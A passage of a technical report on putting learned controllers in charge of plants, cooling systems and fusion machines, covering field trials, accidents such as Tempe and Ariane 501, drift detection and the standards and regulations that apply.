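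Energy efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline when direct control began, and about 30 per cent better nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But they compared the AI with earlier performance, not with conventional control running over the same period. The model also kept changing, so the version that achieved 30 per cent was not the one operators had first allowed to take control. Because the local constraints did not depend on the learned model, these changes were less risky than they would have been in a plant without a separate check.

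It is unclear whether the system still runs in this form. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it in the present tense and repeats the 40 per cent figure from 2016, but Google does not seem to have published recent results. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve. Meta has adopted a similar idea, and its *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports lower energy and water use in various weather conditions.

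### A campus and a shopping complex

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month tests by a team from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building-management systems. The team tested a learned controller on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days. The team ignored the first two hours after every handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller, and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the complex.

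Engineers can run an A/B test on a plant by alternating days between the learned controller and the existing rules, provided that the plant settles quickly and a bad day does no lasting harm. Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so the learned controller was compared with a better baseline than many buildings would provide.

Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It could guarantee the 59 constraints on commands by discarding any combination that broke one. Another 24 constraints applied to later sensor readings, which the controller could only predict. It predicted them with ten neural networks and added a margin based on how much the networks disagreed. For example, if the water had to stay below 7.2°C and the networks predicted a maximum of 7.0°C on average, with a standard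 deviation of 0.3°C, the controller would treat the prediction as 7.3°C and reject the command.

The constraints on readings allowed small violations, and the learned controller met them about as often as the rule-based controller did. The constraints had been hard to write because building managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every one in advance. At times the constraints conflicted and left no permitted command, so the rule-based controller took over, as it also did if a violation exceeded the tolerance. Trane and the developers could also switch the learned controller off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

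*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts these trials as reinforcement learning, but does not count the cooling of Google's own data centres without a public primary source establishing that it uses reinforcement learning.

The 2026 survey also describes the trials as two live experiments, not a lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to Google's. In both systems, learned networks predict the results of possible commands and a search picks the best one that the constraints permit, so the distinction between the methods matters less for safety than it may seem.

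The trials also confirmed that logs from a conventional controller can be a poor basis for a new one. Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on such logs often predicted accurately without using the proposed command at all. The controller's rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict well from the plant's state alone. They were therefore useless for choosing between commands, and this could not be detected from their prediction error, which was low.

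The team responded with a few dozen tests of cause and effect. One checked whether a network's predicted energy use changed correctly when its input showed one chiller running instead of two. The team made the combined score on these tests, rather than prediction error, the main criterion for deploying a new model. It also stopped training on the rule-based controller's logs, even though those logs were about ten times as large as the learned controller's. To make the learned controller's data more varied, the team had it try a promising but uncertain command in about 5 per cent of cycles, or roughly 14 times in a full day. Operators could not allow this much experimentation in a plant where one bad command could cause an injury.

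### Weaker results and weak baselines

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* is a rare report of a learned controller that did worse in the field. Over 90 simulated days, it cut operating costs by 18 per cent compared with a rule-based controller. Over three days on the real system, its costs were 4 per cent higher than the rule-based controller's, and its temperature measure of supply security was 3.5 kelvin, compared with 1.1. Its carbon dioxide emissions were slightly lower. Three days are too few to settle which controller is better, but the simulator had clearly overestimated the learned controller's performance, even though the team had calibrated it.

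A learned controller can also look good because it was compared with a weak one. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), a simulator-trained controller drove a real loader without further training. When the target speed swung smoothly between 2 metres a second forwards and 2 backwards, its typical error was 0.91 metres a second, against 2.35 for a PID controller. The PID controller was easy to beat on this test because it lagged so far behind the target that it was often driving the wrong way. A loader that never moved would have had an error of 1.41.

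### Fusion machines

Tokamaks, fusion machines such as DIII-D and MAST Upgrade, have much faster control loops, and data from them have been published. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues gave a neural network command of the 18 coils that shape the plasma at DIII-D. The network read the magnetic sensors and sent new commands every 0.25 milliseconds. Seven of the twelve authors work for the fusion company Next Step Fusion.

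The researchers gave the network more control in steps. In the first test, they kept a separate, faster controller running to stabilise the plasma's vertical position. In the next shot, they extended the network's time in control from half a second to three seconds, longer than any training run, and switched the separate controller off partway through. Control did not get worse, but the heating was stronger than in the reference case and the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Later networks kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres of its target, although one point near the plasma's edge was typically about 4 centimetres off vertically.

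The researchers could run these tests at the end of a shot, after other scientists had collected their data, so a failure would have done little harm. For a future power plant, Subbotin and colleagues propose treating any state outside the trained range as a failure that activates machine protection. The network would then operate only within limits that a different system enforces.

Vertical control is more hazardous at EXL-50U, a tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN. Like the small plant, its plasma is unstable, and if the plasma escapes vertically, the resulting forces could damage the machine's structure. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that 38 per cent of 251 recent shots ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and that vertical escapes made up 77 per cent of the identified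 causes.

Researchers trained a network in simulation, where it acted every 0.1 milliseconds, and then froze its parameters. In more than ten shots, it took over control of the plasma from the PID controller for a short, preset period. For seven of these, they compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the first 100 under the network. The average error was usually between 1 and 5 millimetres for both, and the network used less voltage every time. PID always ran first, so the network started with a plasma that was already under control. The seven comparisons also cover only 0.7 seconds of the network's operation.

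One shot shows why the short window matters. The network held the plasma steady for 100 milliseconds. Then the plasma current began to fall, which changed how the plasma responded, and its position drifted and oscillated more and more. The network stayed in command for another 100 milliseconds because the handover was scheduled rather than triggered by a monitor. The plasma also moved a long way after the ordinary controller took over again, but Xing and colleagues exclude that period from their assessment. Knowing the state of the plasma at the handover would help someone decide whether to promote the network.

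A third project used past experiments instead of a physics simulator. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for plasma temperature and rotation on a model learned from about 16,000 DIII-D shots, or roughly 20 hours of plasma. The archive contained smooth measurements that other software had reconstructed after each shot, while a live controller receives noisier ones. The team therefore trained another network to turn the archived readings into realistic live ones for the controller's training. They report that running the controller on the real machine was feasible under difficult actuator conditions.

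### Optimising inside other systems' limits

These cases differ most in how much time anyone has to correct a mistake:

| System | Control cycle | What the model commands | What can take over | Likely cost of a bad command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | Unpublished; operators had acted about every 15 minutes | Two valves | Operators using the normal control system | Spoiled product, wasted steam |
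| Google cooling | 5 minutes | Cooling equipment | Local rules or operators | Wasted energy, overheated servers |
| Campus and complex | 5 minutes | 12 cooling settings | Rule-based controller | Discomfort, wasted energy |
| DIII-D shape | 0.25 milliseconds | 18 coils | Separate vertical controller in some tests | Lost plasma, contact with the wall |
| EXL-50U position | 0.1 milliseconds in simulation | Voltage for vertical control | PID controller at a preset time | Lost plasma, heavy forces on the machine |

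The slow systems could use advisory mode because an operator had minutes to consider each command. The fusion controllers issued 4,000 commands a second, too many for anyone to review, so those teams went from simulation to brief periods of control, which limited the possible harm. None of these teams reports a long trial in pure shadow mode before giving the controller command. At the two commercial sites, the controller's recommendations had no effect on the plant until an operator turned a switch, but Luo and colleagues do not say how long this lasted.

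In every industrial case, the learned controller optimised a process while other systems provided the protection. ENEOS chose a task that conventional automation had failed to solve and left its working PID loops unchanged. Its four-year record therefore supports using a learned controller to save steam within enforced limits, but not replacing an interlock with a neural network, which nobody at the plant tried. As in Simplex, a simpler system is ready to take over, but the companies have not published a proof that it would always do so in time.

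EXL-50U comes closest to an exception, because keeping the plasma in position is necessary to protect the machine. But the network replaced an ordinary controller for only a fraction of a second, on an experimental machine that already loses its plasma often.

A controller with no safety function can still make a plant more dangerous if it triggers the plant's protection too often. Suppose an interlock fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the old controller triggers it once a year, the interlock fails about once a century. If a new controller saves energy by running closer to the limit and triggers the interlock every month, the interlock fails about once every eight years. The ENEOS and Google accounts don't report how often the protective systems acted before and after the learned controller took command, so outsiders can't tell whether the savings came with more frequent use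 of those systems.

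## Accidents and gradual failures in operation

The industrial controllers in the previous section all relied on safeguards outside the model to limit the damage if the model went wrong. Official accident investigations show how those safeguards can fail. Because an investigation starts from an accident, it can prove that a system can fail in a particular way, but not how often it does. Three of the most useful reports concern cars and a rocket rather than industrial plants.

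### Tempe: the car's own emergency brakes were off

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving software was in control, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

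| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None, at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately unknown object and vehicle | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed for one second |
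| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alarm for the operator, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. It could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake.

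Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to recheck the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm sounded to alert her when the second began. By the time the second ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

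The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. This was the reverse of shadow mode, since the experimental system controlled the car while the established one was inactive.

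Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The real benefit might have been smaller, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a steady walking pace. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top of the system's stated range for pedestrians, when the system would have started braking. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by making Volvo's system available during automated driving. Engineers face the same problem in a plant when a candidate model and an interlock can both move a valve. They have to decide which command takes priority before the candidate takes control.

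Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, with one death. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one death in 9,000 trips to one in 2 million. Even that interval assumes that the software and traffic stayed the same throughout.

### San Francisco: a fallback that acted on a false picture

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two reports.

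The woman entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later and struck her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It started moving again at 1.83 seconds, with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

The software had wrongly identified a side impact, so it followed its programming to pull over and reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car should have stayed still because a person was under it, though pulling out of traffic may be sensible after a minor side impact. It stopped only because her body resisted its motion and made a wheel spin, which triggered a degraded mode. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres. Remote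 staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the problem lay in the design. The same weakness can affect a plant's fallback controller. If a sensor or a learned estimate misidentifies the plant's state, the fallback may correctly carry out a procedure meant for a different emergency.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote staff before moving. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for stopping and blocking traffic may have influenced the design. When Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, it told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

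The commissioned reports should be read cautiously. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the company as favourably as possible. There is less reason to doubt the timings, because they reflect badly on Cruise. Case evidence also depends on what companies disclose. Cruise acknowledges that one reason the California regulator gave for suspending its driverless permits was that the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the next morning.

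### Ariane 501: two copies of the same mistake

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. Two inertial reference systems measured the rocket's movements in parallel. The main computer used one and would switch to the other if the first failed. The rocket carried no machine learning, but the backup system was like a shadow model in that it processed live data without affecting the flight.

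Ariane 5's active and standby units had identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the standby unit shut down at 36.7 seconds and the active one about 0.05 seconds later, for the same reason. When the main computer needed the standby unit, that unit had already failed in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle, according to SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error*.

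Both units had tried to store a number related to horizontal velocity in a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data, and the main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The resulting forces tore the rocket apart.

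The software had worked on Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity built up only a fifth as fast. The faulty calculation aligned the instruments before launch and served no purpose after Ariane 5 lifted off, but the project had kept it rather than change software with a good record. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three either could not grow too large or had a wide margin.

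The Inquiry Board criticised a bias towards guarding against random hardware failures. A second unit is a good remedy for these because independent faults seldom disable both units at once. But if a certain input always disables the software, two copies that receive that input will both fail.

Rolling back to an earlier version of a learned model protects a plant against a bad update, but may not help with an unfamiliar feedstock. The earlier version may have learned from much of the same data as its replacement and usually reads the same sensors, so the feedstock could make both fail. A simple controller with different software is a better backup, provided that it doesn't depend on the same faulty sensor reading.

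Testing had also missed the error. The project ran many closed-loop simulations of the flight but replaced the two reference systems with software substitutes. The Inquiry Board concluded that including the real units could have revealed the fault. ESA promised in *Ariane 501* (1996) to use real equipment in such tests wherever possible and to test the units' electronics on real trajectories.

### When the plant changes around the model

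Ariane's software encountered new conditions all at once, but a plant can leave a model's operating domain gradually. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes how this happens to soft sensors, models that estimate quantities from other measurements. Their estimates can become biased after sensor drift, a feedstock change, maintenance or a switch to a different control policy. Promoting a candidate also switches the control policy, so it can invalidate other models that engineers tested under the old controller.

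New samples, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days, during which the biased estimates can affect control and alarms. The paper proposes a separate layer that reads shift logs and maintenance records, infers the likely cause of the error and applies a limited correction. The layer still needs testing in longer closed-loop production runs.

An instrument can also give a wrong reading without wearing out. In September 2022, liquid naphtha overflowed a drum at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, before a fatal fire. The US Chemical Safety Board found that one gauge calculated the drum's level from pressure, using a density close to that of water. Naphtha is about 28 per cent lighter. The reading levelled off at around 67 per cent of the gauge's range when the liquid had passed the top, and never reached the highest alarm point. A radar gauge and a sight glass correctly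 showed that the liquid had reached the top. A model that read only the pressure gauge would have received a steady and plausible but incorrect level.

Plant owners seldom publish accounts of learned models that drifted in service, so much of the recent evidence comes from research tests. *Staying Alive* (2025) tested a neural network for a catalytic cracker, a refinery unit, under several process changes. The unmaintained network's error was 10 to 100 times as high after a valve leak or a rise in pressure drop as after the other changes. One method updated the network with each new data point in less than a second, which is fast enough for many plants, but every update creates an unvalidated version of the network.

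The models used in safety systems also drift. *BALLAST* (2026) tested a safety filter whose model of the pumps no longer matched the simulated plant, and concluded that the model needs retraining once drift exceeds about 15 per cent. It estimated that retraining would take two to four days but did not measure this. It also did not test how its separate attack detector would respond to real pump wear.

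### Detecting drift: false alarms against delay

Engineers can detect drift by tracking residuals, the differences between what a model predicted and what happened. In the small plant from the first section, the live controller should halve the error x, so the predicted next error is 0.5x. Suppose random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.02, and deposits in a pipe begin to add 0.02 to x at every cycle. The average residual then shifts from zero to one standard deviation.

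The simplest control chart raises an alarm when a single residual is more than three standard deviations from zero. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a software vendor's guide. But the chart takes 44 cycles on average to detect the deposits.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart is faster because it adds up small deviations. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the rule for an upward shift:

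C(t) = max(0, C(t-1) + y(t) - k)

y is the residual measured in standard deviations, and k, here 0.5, is usually half the shift engineers want to catch. The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. A second sum detects downward shifts.

Suppose the first seven residuals after the deposits begin are 1.3, 0.2, 1.9, 1.1, 0.7, 2.4 and 1.6. The sum goes 0.8, 0.5, 1.9, 2.5, 2.7, 4.6, 5.7. With h = 5 the alarm sounds on the seventh cycle, although no single residual has reached 3. Standard calculations give these averages:

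| Chart | Cycles between false alarms | Cycles to detect the deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Single residual beyond 3 | 370 | 44 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 168 | 8.4 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | About 9,500 | 16 |
| CUSUM, h = 12 | About 520,000 | 24 |

If the plant cycles once a second, h = 5 gives 186 false alarms a day, while h = 12 gives one about every six days and detects the deposits only 14 seconds later. Raising the threshold delays detection much more when the change is smaller. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 140 cycles to detect at h = 5 and about 5,700 at h = 12. In real plants, successive residuals are often correlated, which can make false alarms more frequent than the table shows.

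After maintenance, when a change may be present from the first cycle, engineers can start the sum halfway to the threshold. For h = 5, SigmaXL calculates that this cuts the average detection delay from 10.4 cycles to 6.35, with a false alarm every 430 cycles.

What engineers measure can matter more than the threshold they set. If wear raised the small plant's growth factor from 1.1 to 1.3, the residuals would still average zero and their spread would grow by only 4 per cent. The chart would barely change, although the same wear roughly halves the error at which the monitor must remove the candidate. Engineers could instead track the product of each residual and the error that preceded it, which averages zero before the wear and more than zero afterwards. This would probably reveal the change within a few hundred cycles.

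*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found a similar problem in a comparison of general-purpose detectors. One detector, which compares the distributions of individual variables, flagged up to 90 per cent of the days with drift. Another gave very few false alarms but, with its default settings, detected almost no drift. A low false-alarm rate is therefore reassuring only if the team has also checked that the detector responds to artificial drift.

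Some detectors track the plant's performance instead of a model's predictions. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (de Menezes Rebello et al., 2026) proposes one for a gas-separation process. The detector adds up unfavourable deviations from the performance achieved after the last optimisation and starts retraining when the total reaches a limit. If retraining started only after the plant broke a constraint, the plant would run outside specification while it settled and generated new training data.

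### Returning control to people

After a drift alarm or a monitor's intervention, control may pass to a person. If an operator of the small plant needed ten cycles to respond and the actuator did nothing in the meantime, the monitor would have to remove the candidate when the error reached 0.84, instead of 3.64, to keep the error within 5. If the operator needed 20 cycles, no threshold would be safe, because one bad command at zero error could start an error that grew past 5 before the operator acted. An unstable plant like this needs an automatic fallback, however skilled its operators are.

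People also become less alert when automation works well. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

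*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) uses a lumberjack analogy to describe the broader pattern. More automation improves routine performance, but people become much worse at monitoring the system and reacting to its failures. A model that works well for a long time can therefore weaken the human oversight that helped justify putting it in control.

Operators can also lose skill, even if they stay alert. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reviews research going back to Bainbridge's 1983 warning that automation removes the everyday work that prepares operators for abnormal conditions. Unused skills decay, and cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. Airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Plant operators may likewise remember how to move a valve but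 take longer to work out which one to move. At Yokkaichi, a learned controller has run two valves since 2022, so operators hired since then may have had little practice at either task. Drills should include diagnosis as well as manual control.

Even skilled staff can't help if too many systems need them at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some delayed cars added to the congestion. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", apparently not a fault in the cars' software.

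Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Many more staff are needed when a single event causes many cars to request help at once. If each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help every ten hours, fewer than two staff are busy on average. If a blackout makes every car request that help every ten minutes, the company needs 100. A plant with many learned controllers could face the same surge if one power dip or failed sensor caused all their monitors to hand over control at the same time.

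Operators at the Toledo refinery faced such a surge, although no machine learning was involved. Over nearly 12 hours, one control console received 3,712 alarms. A common definition of an alarm flood is more than ten in ten minutes. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., but an operator did not radio the workers outside until 6:17, and about 50 more alarms arrived in between. One operator recalled that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in". The refinery had no simulator where operators could practise for an upset in its crude oil unit. The CSB concluded that the flood delayed the response and contributed to the fire.

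*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) studied how people take over from automatic control in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants responded to equipment failures, including two in which automatic control stopped working. The hardest scenario included an alarm flood. Four groups received different levels of support, from basic alarms to an AI adviser. Measures from ordinary plant logs helped to predict whether a participant would respond correctly. Most participants were chemical engineering students, so the results may not apply to experienced operators, but a plant could collect similar data during its own drills.

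The Toledo refinery's new owner has revised its alarm policy. According to the CSB, it now measures alarm floods daily and monthly, and reviews each case where a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

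## What standards and regulators require

After testing a candidate model, engineers may still need to satisfy a regulator, an insurer or an outside assessor before it can control the system. Laws are binding, but most technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract relies on them. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), European machinery law sets minimum health and safety requirements, and manufacturers take the details from standards written to match it. Official advice has even less force than standards, but ignoring it can be risky. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) points out that courts treat even purely informative standards documents as a guide to what the profession considers good practice.

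A plant owner needs to know whether the documents described below allow a learned model to perform a safety function, and whether the model has to stay frozen. None of them sets a minimum period in shadow mode. A shadow trial is one of several forms of evidence, and the owner has to explain what it supports.

### IEC 61508 and learned software

IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, limits the probability of random faults, such as a worn-out relay. It also prescribes development methods to prevent systematic faults, which are mistakes in design. A neural network that responds badly to an unfamiliar feedstock has a systematic fault, but it has no written design in which a reviewer could find the mistake. Ladkin therefore argues that the standard's methods do not work for "black box" software. Statistical testing is an alternative in theory, but its use for safety software is controversial.

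According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip-maker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI above safety integrity level 1 and is neutral at level 1. But the entry in the standard covers only AI used to correct faults. "Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, because engineers can depart from the advice if they justify doing so to the assessor. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) nevertheless described AI as previously forbidden in industries that use the standard. It expressed hope that the EU's AI Act would open those industries to AI, but the Act adds duties and does not relax IEC 61508.

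Most learned controllers avoid the problem because nobody relies on them for protection. The 2010 edition lets engineers treat an ordinary control system as not safety-related if they keep it separate from the protection system and claim a dangerous failure rate no lower than one per 100,000 hours. The protection system must then provide the remaining risk reduction. The controllers at Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres similarly had safeguards outside the model.

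The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) would deal with AI directly. It adds definitions of "software technology classes", and voting on it closed in May 2025. Its general requirements were still unpublished in April 2026, with publication scheduled for September. According to BSI, the British standards body, they cover Class I software, and also Class II software if used in combination with a second document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

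### Classes of technology and levels of use

These classes come from ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (final draft 2023, published January 2024). Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Existing techniques cover Class II only in part and Class III not at all, according to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026).

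The class depends on what engineers can establish about the technology, so neural networks can fall into different classes. The two-neuron network that reproduced the small plant's live controller would probably belong to Class I, because engineers can prove what it does everywhere in its range, but a network with millions of parameters would not belong to that class.

TR 5469 also sorts AI by how engineers use it. The plant examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the report:

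| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A network that decides when to shut down a reactor |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network that checks the shutdown system's sensors |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, for a function that can decide automatically | Software that helps write the shutdown rules |
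| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | Software that helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller whose mistakes trigger an interlock |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A candidate in a well-isolated shadow trial |

Promoting a model can change its level without changing its parameters. In shadow mode, the candidate is at level D if the isolation works. The ISO/IEC report gives a hypervisor, like the one on the pendulum and rover, as an example of suitable separation. Once the candidate moves a valve, it is usually at level C, because it can change how often the interlocks have to act, which is the ISO/IEC report's example of level C. An assessor who accepted only the shadow trial has not considered that risk.

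Ladkin objects that TR 5469 fits controllers poorly. The report describes an AI system as a model that contains knowledge and an algorithm that queries the model, for instance to make a prediction. The algorithm contains little knowledge of the application, so engineers can often check it like ordinary software. Ladkin argues that an adaptive controller does not divide this way, because the network itself issues the commands, and concludes that any protection must sit between the controller and the actuators. The report gives prediction only as an example of an output, so the fact that controllers issue commands instead is a less serious objection. The more serious problem is that checking the conventional software around a controller leaves the main source of danger unexamined.

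TR 5469 is informative and contains no requirements, but its successor, TS 22440, will contain them. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, and BSI reports that AI and functional safety specialists are writing the series together. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on 11 April 2026. The draft of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for Class II software, so a delay to TS 22440 would leave a gap in IEC 61508.

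ISA (2024) lists IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 or ISO 13849 for manufacturing. An ISO technical report on machinery (2021) covers machine learning designed to act within specific limits, but excludes safety systems that use AI. ANSI's *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (2020) offers guidance on those systems.

### Road vehicles

The car industry has a more developed document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800. It covers any AI method used to perform a safety-related function or act as a safety mechanism. One example it gives of a system within its scope is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which is close to an industrial controller. An earlier standard on automated functions does not cover that system.

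ISO concedes that the field is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so each project must build its own argument that the AI is safe. This flexibility suits a new technology, but it makes the result depend heavily on the people who judge the argument. The specification also covers the years after release, with clauses on collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the argument, and retraining, revalidating, re-approving and redeploying a model, in that order.

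### EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, permits machine learning in safety functions. However, an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines that contain such systems. This wording fits continuously learning models better than frozen ones, so the treatment of frozen models depends on how authorities interpret it. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither an operator nor the machine may then change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

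The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, logging, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A model that only saves steam in a chemical plant would probably belong to neither group.

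Under the Act, a substantial modification normally leads to a new assessment, but a system may keep learning without one if the provider planned the changes in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

### Aviation and nuclear regulators

Aviation regulators have started with frozen models, which do not change in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and assumes that learning ends before approval. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on formal specifications. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which changes in service and needs continuing assurance. The roadmap recommends starting with low-risk uses to gain experience.

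Nuclear regulators mostly apply their existing rules to machine learning. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for the UK regulator, examined whether those rules are suitable. The promising uses it lists include vehicles that clean up old sites, warnings to operators that safety systems are under stress, and automation of simple tasks. None of these replaces a reactor's protection system. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators jointly published advice on AI in nuclear facilities, but it creates no new requirements.

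UK site licences already require licensees to control any modification or experiment that may affect safety, with more scrutiny for the more serious ones. A shadow trial that shared a network with a safety system could count as such an experiment, even though the candidate model sent no commands.

### Advice from the cybersecurity agencies

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary joint guidance from US and allied agencies, with contributions from BP and several technology and security companies. Under the guidance, a system should enter production only after enough testing elsewhere, and then at first for further tests. A shadow trial is one way to run these tests.

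CISA also recommends setting thresholds for returning the plant to non-AI control, such as a minimum level of performance or safety. The owner has to choose the numbers. In the small plant, for example, the monitor could lock out a candidate model after three takeovers in a day. Staff should update existing safety and emergency procedures to cover failures of the model, including how to bypass or replace the model.

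The advice to limit active control without a human in the loop is harder to apply to fast loops such as the one at DIII-D, where nobody could approve each command. CISA recognises that an active system's errors can escalate before operators notice. For models that change control logic, it suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors as points where a person can step in. For a fast loop, people would have to decide beforehand what the model may do, and an automatic monitor would have to enforce those limits.

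### The National Academies' findings

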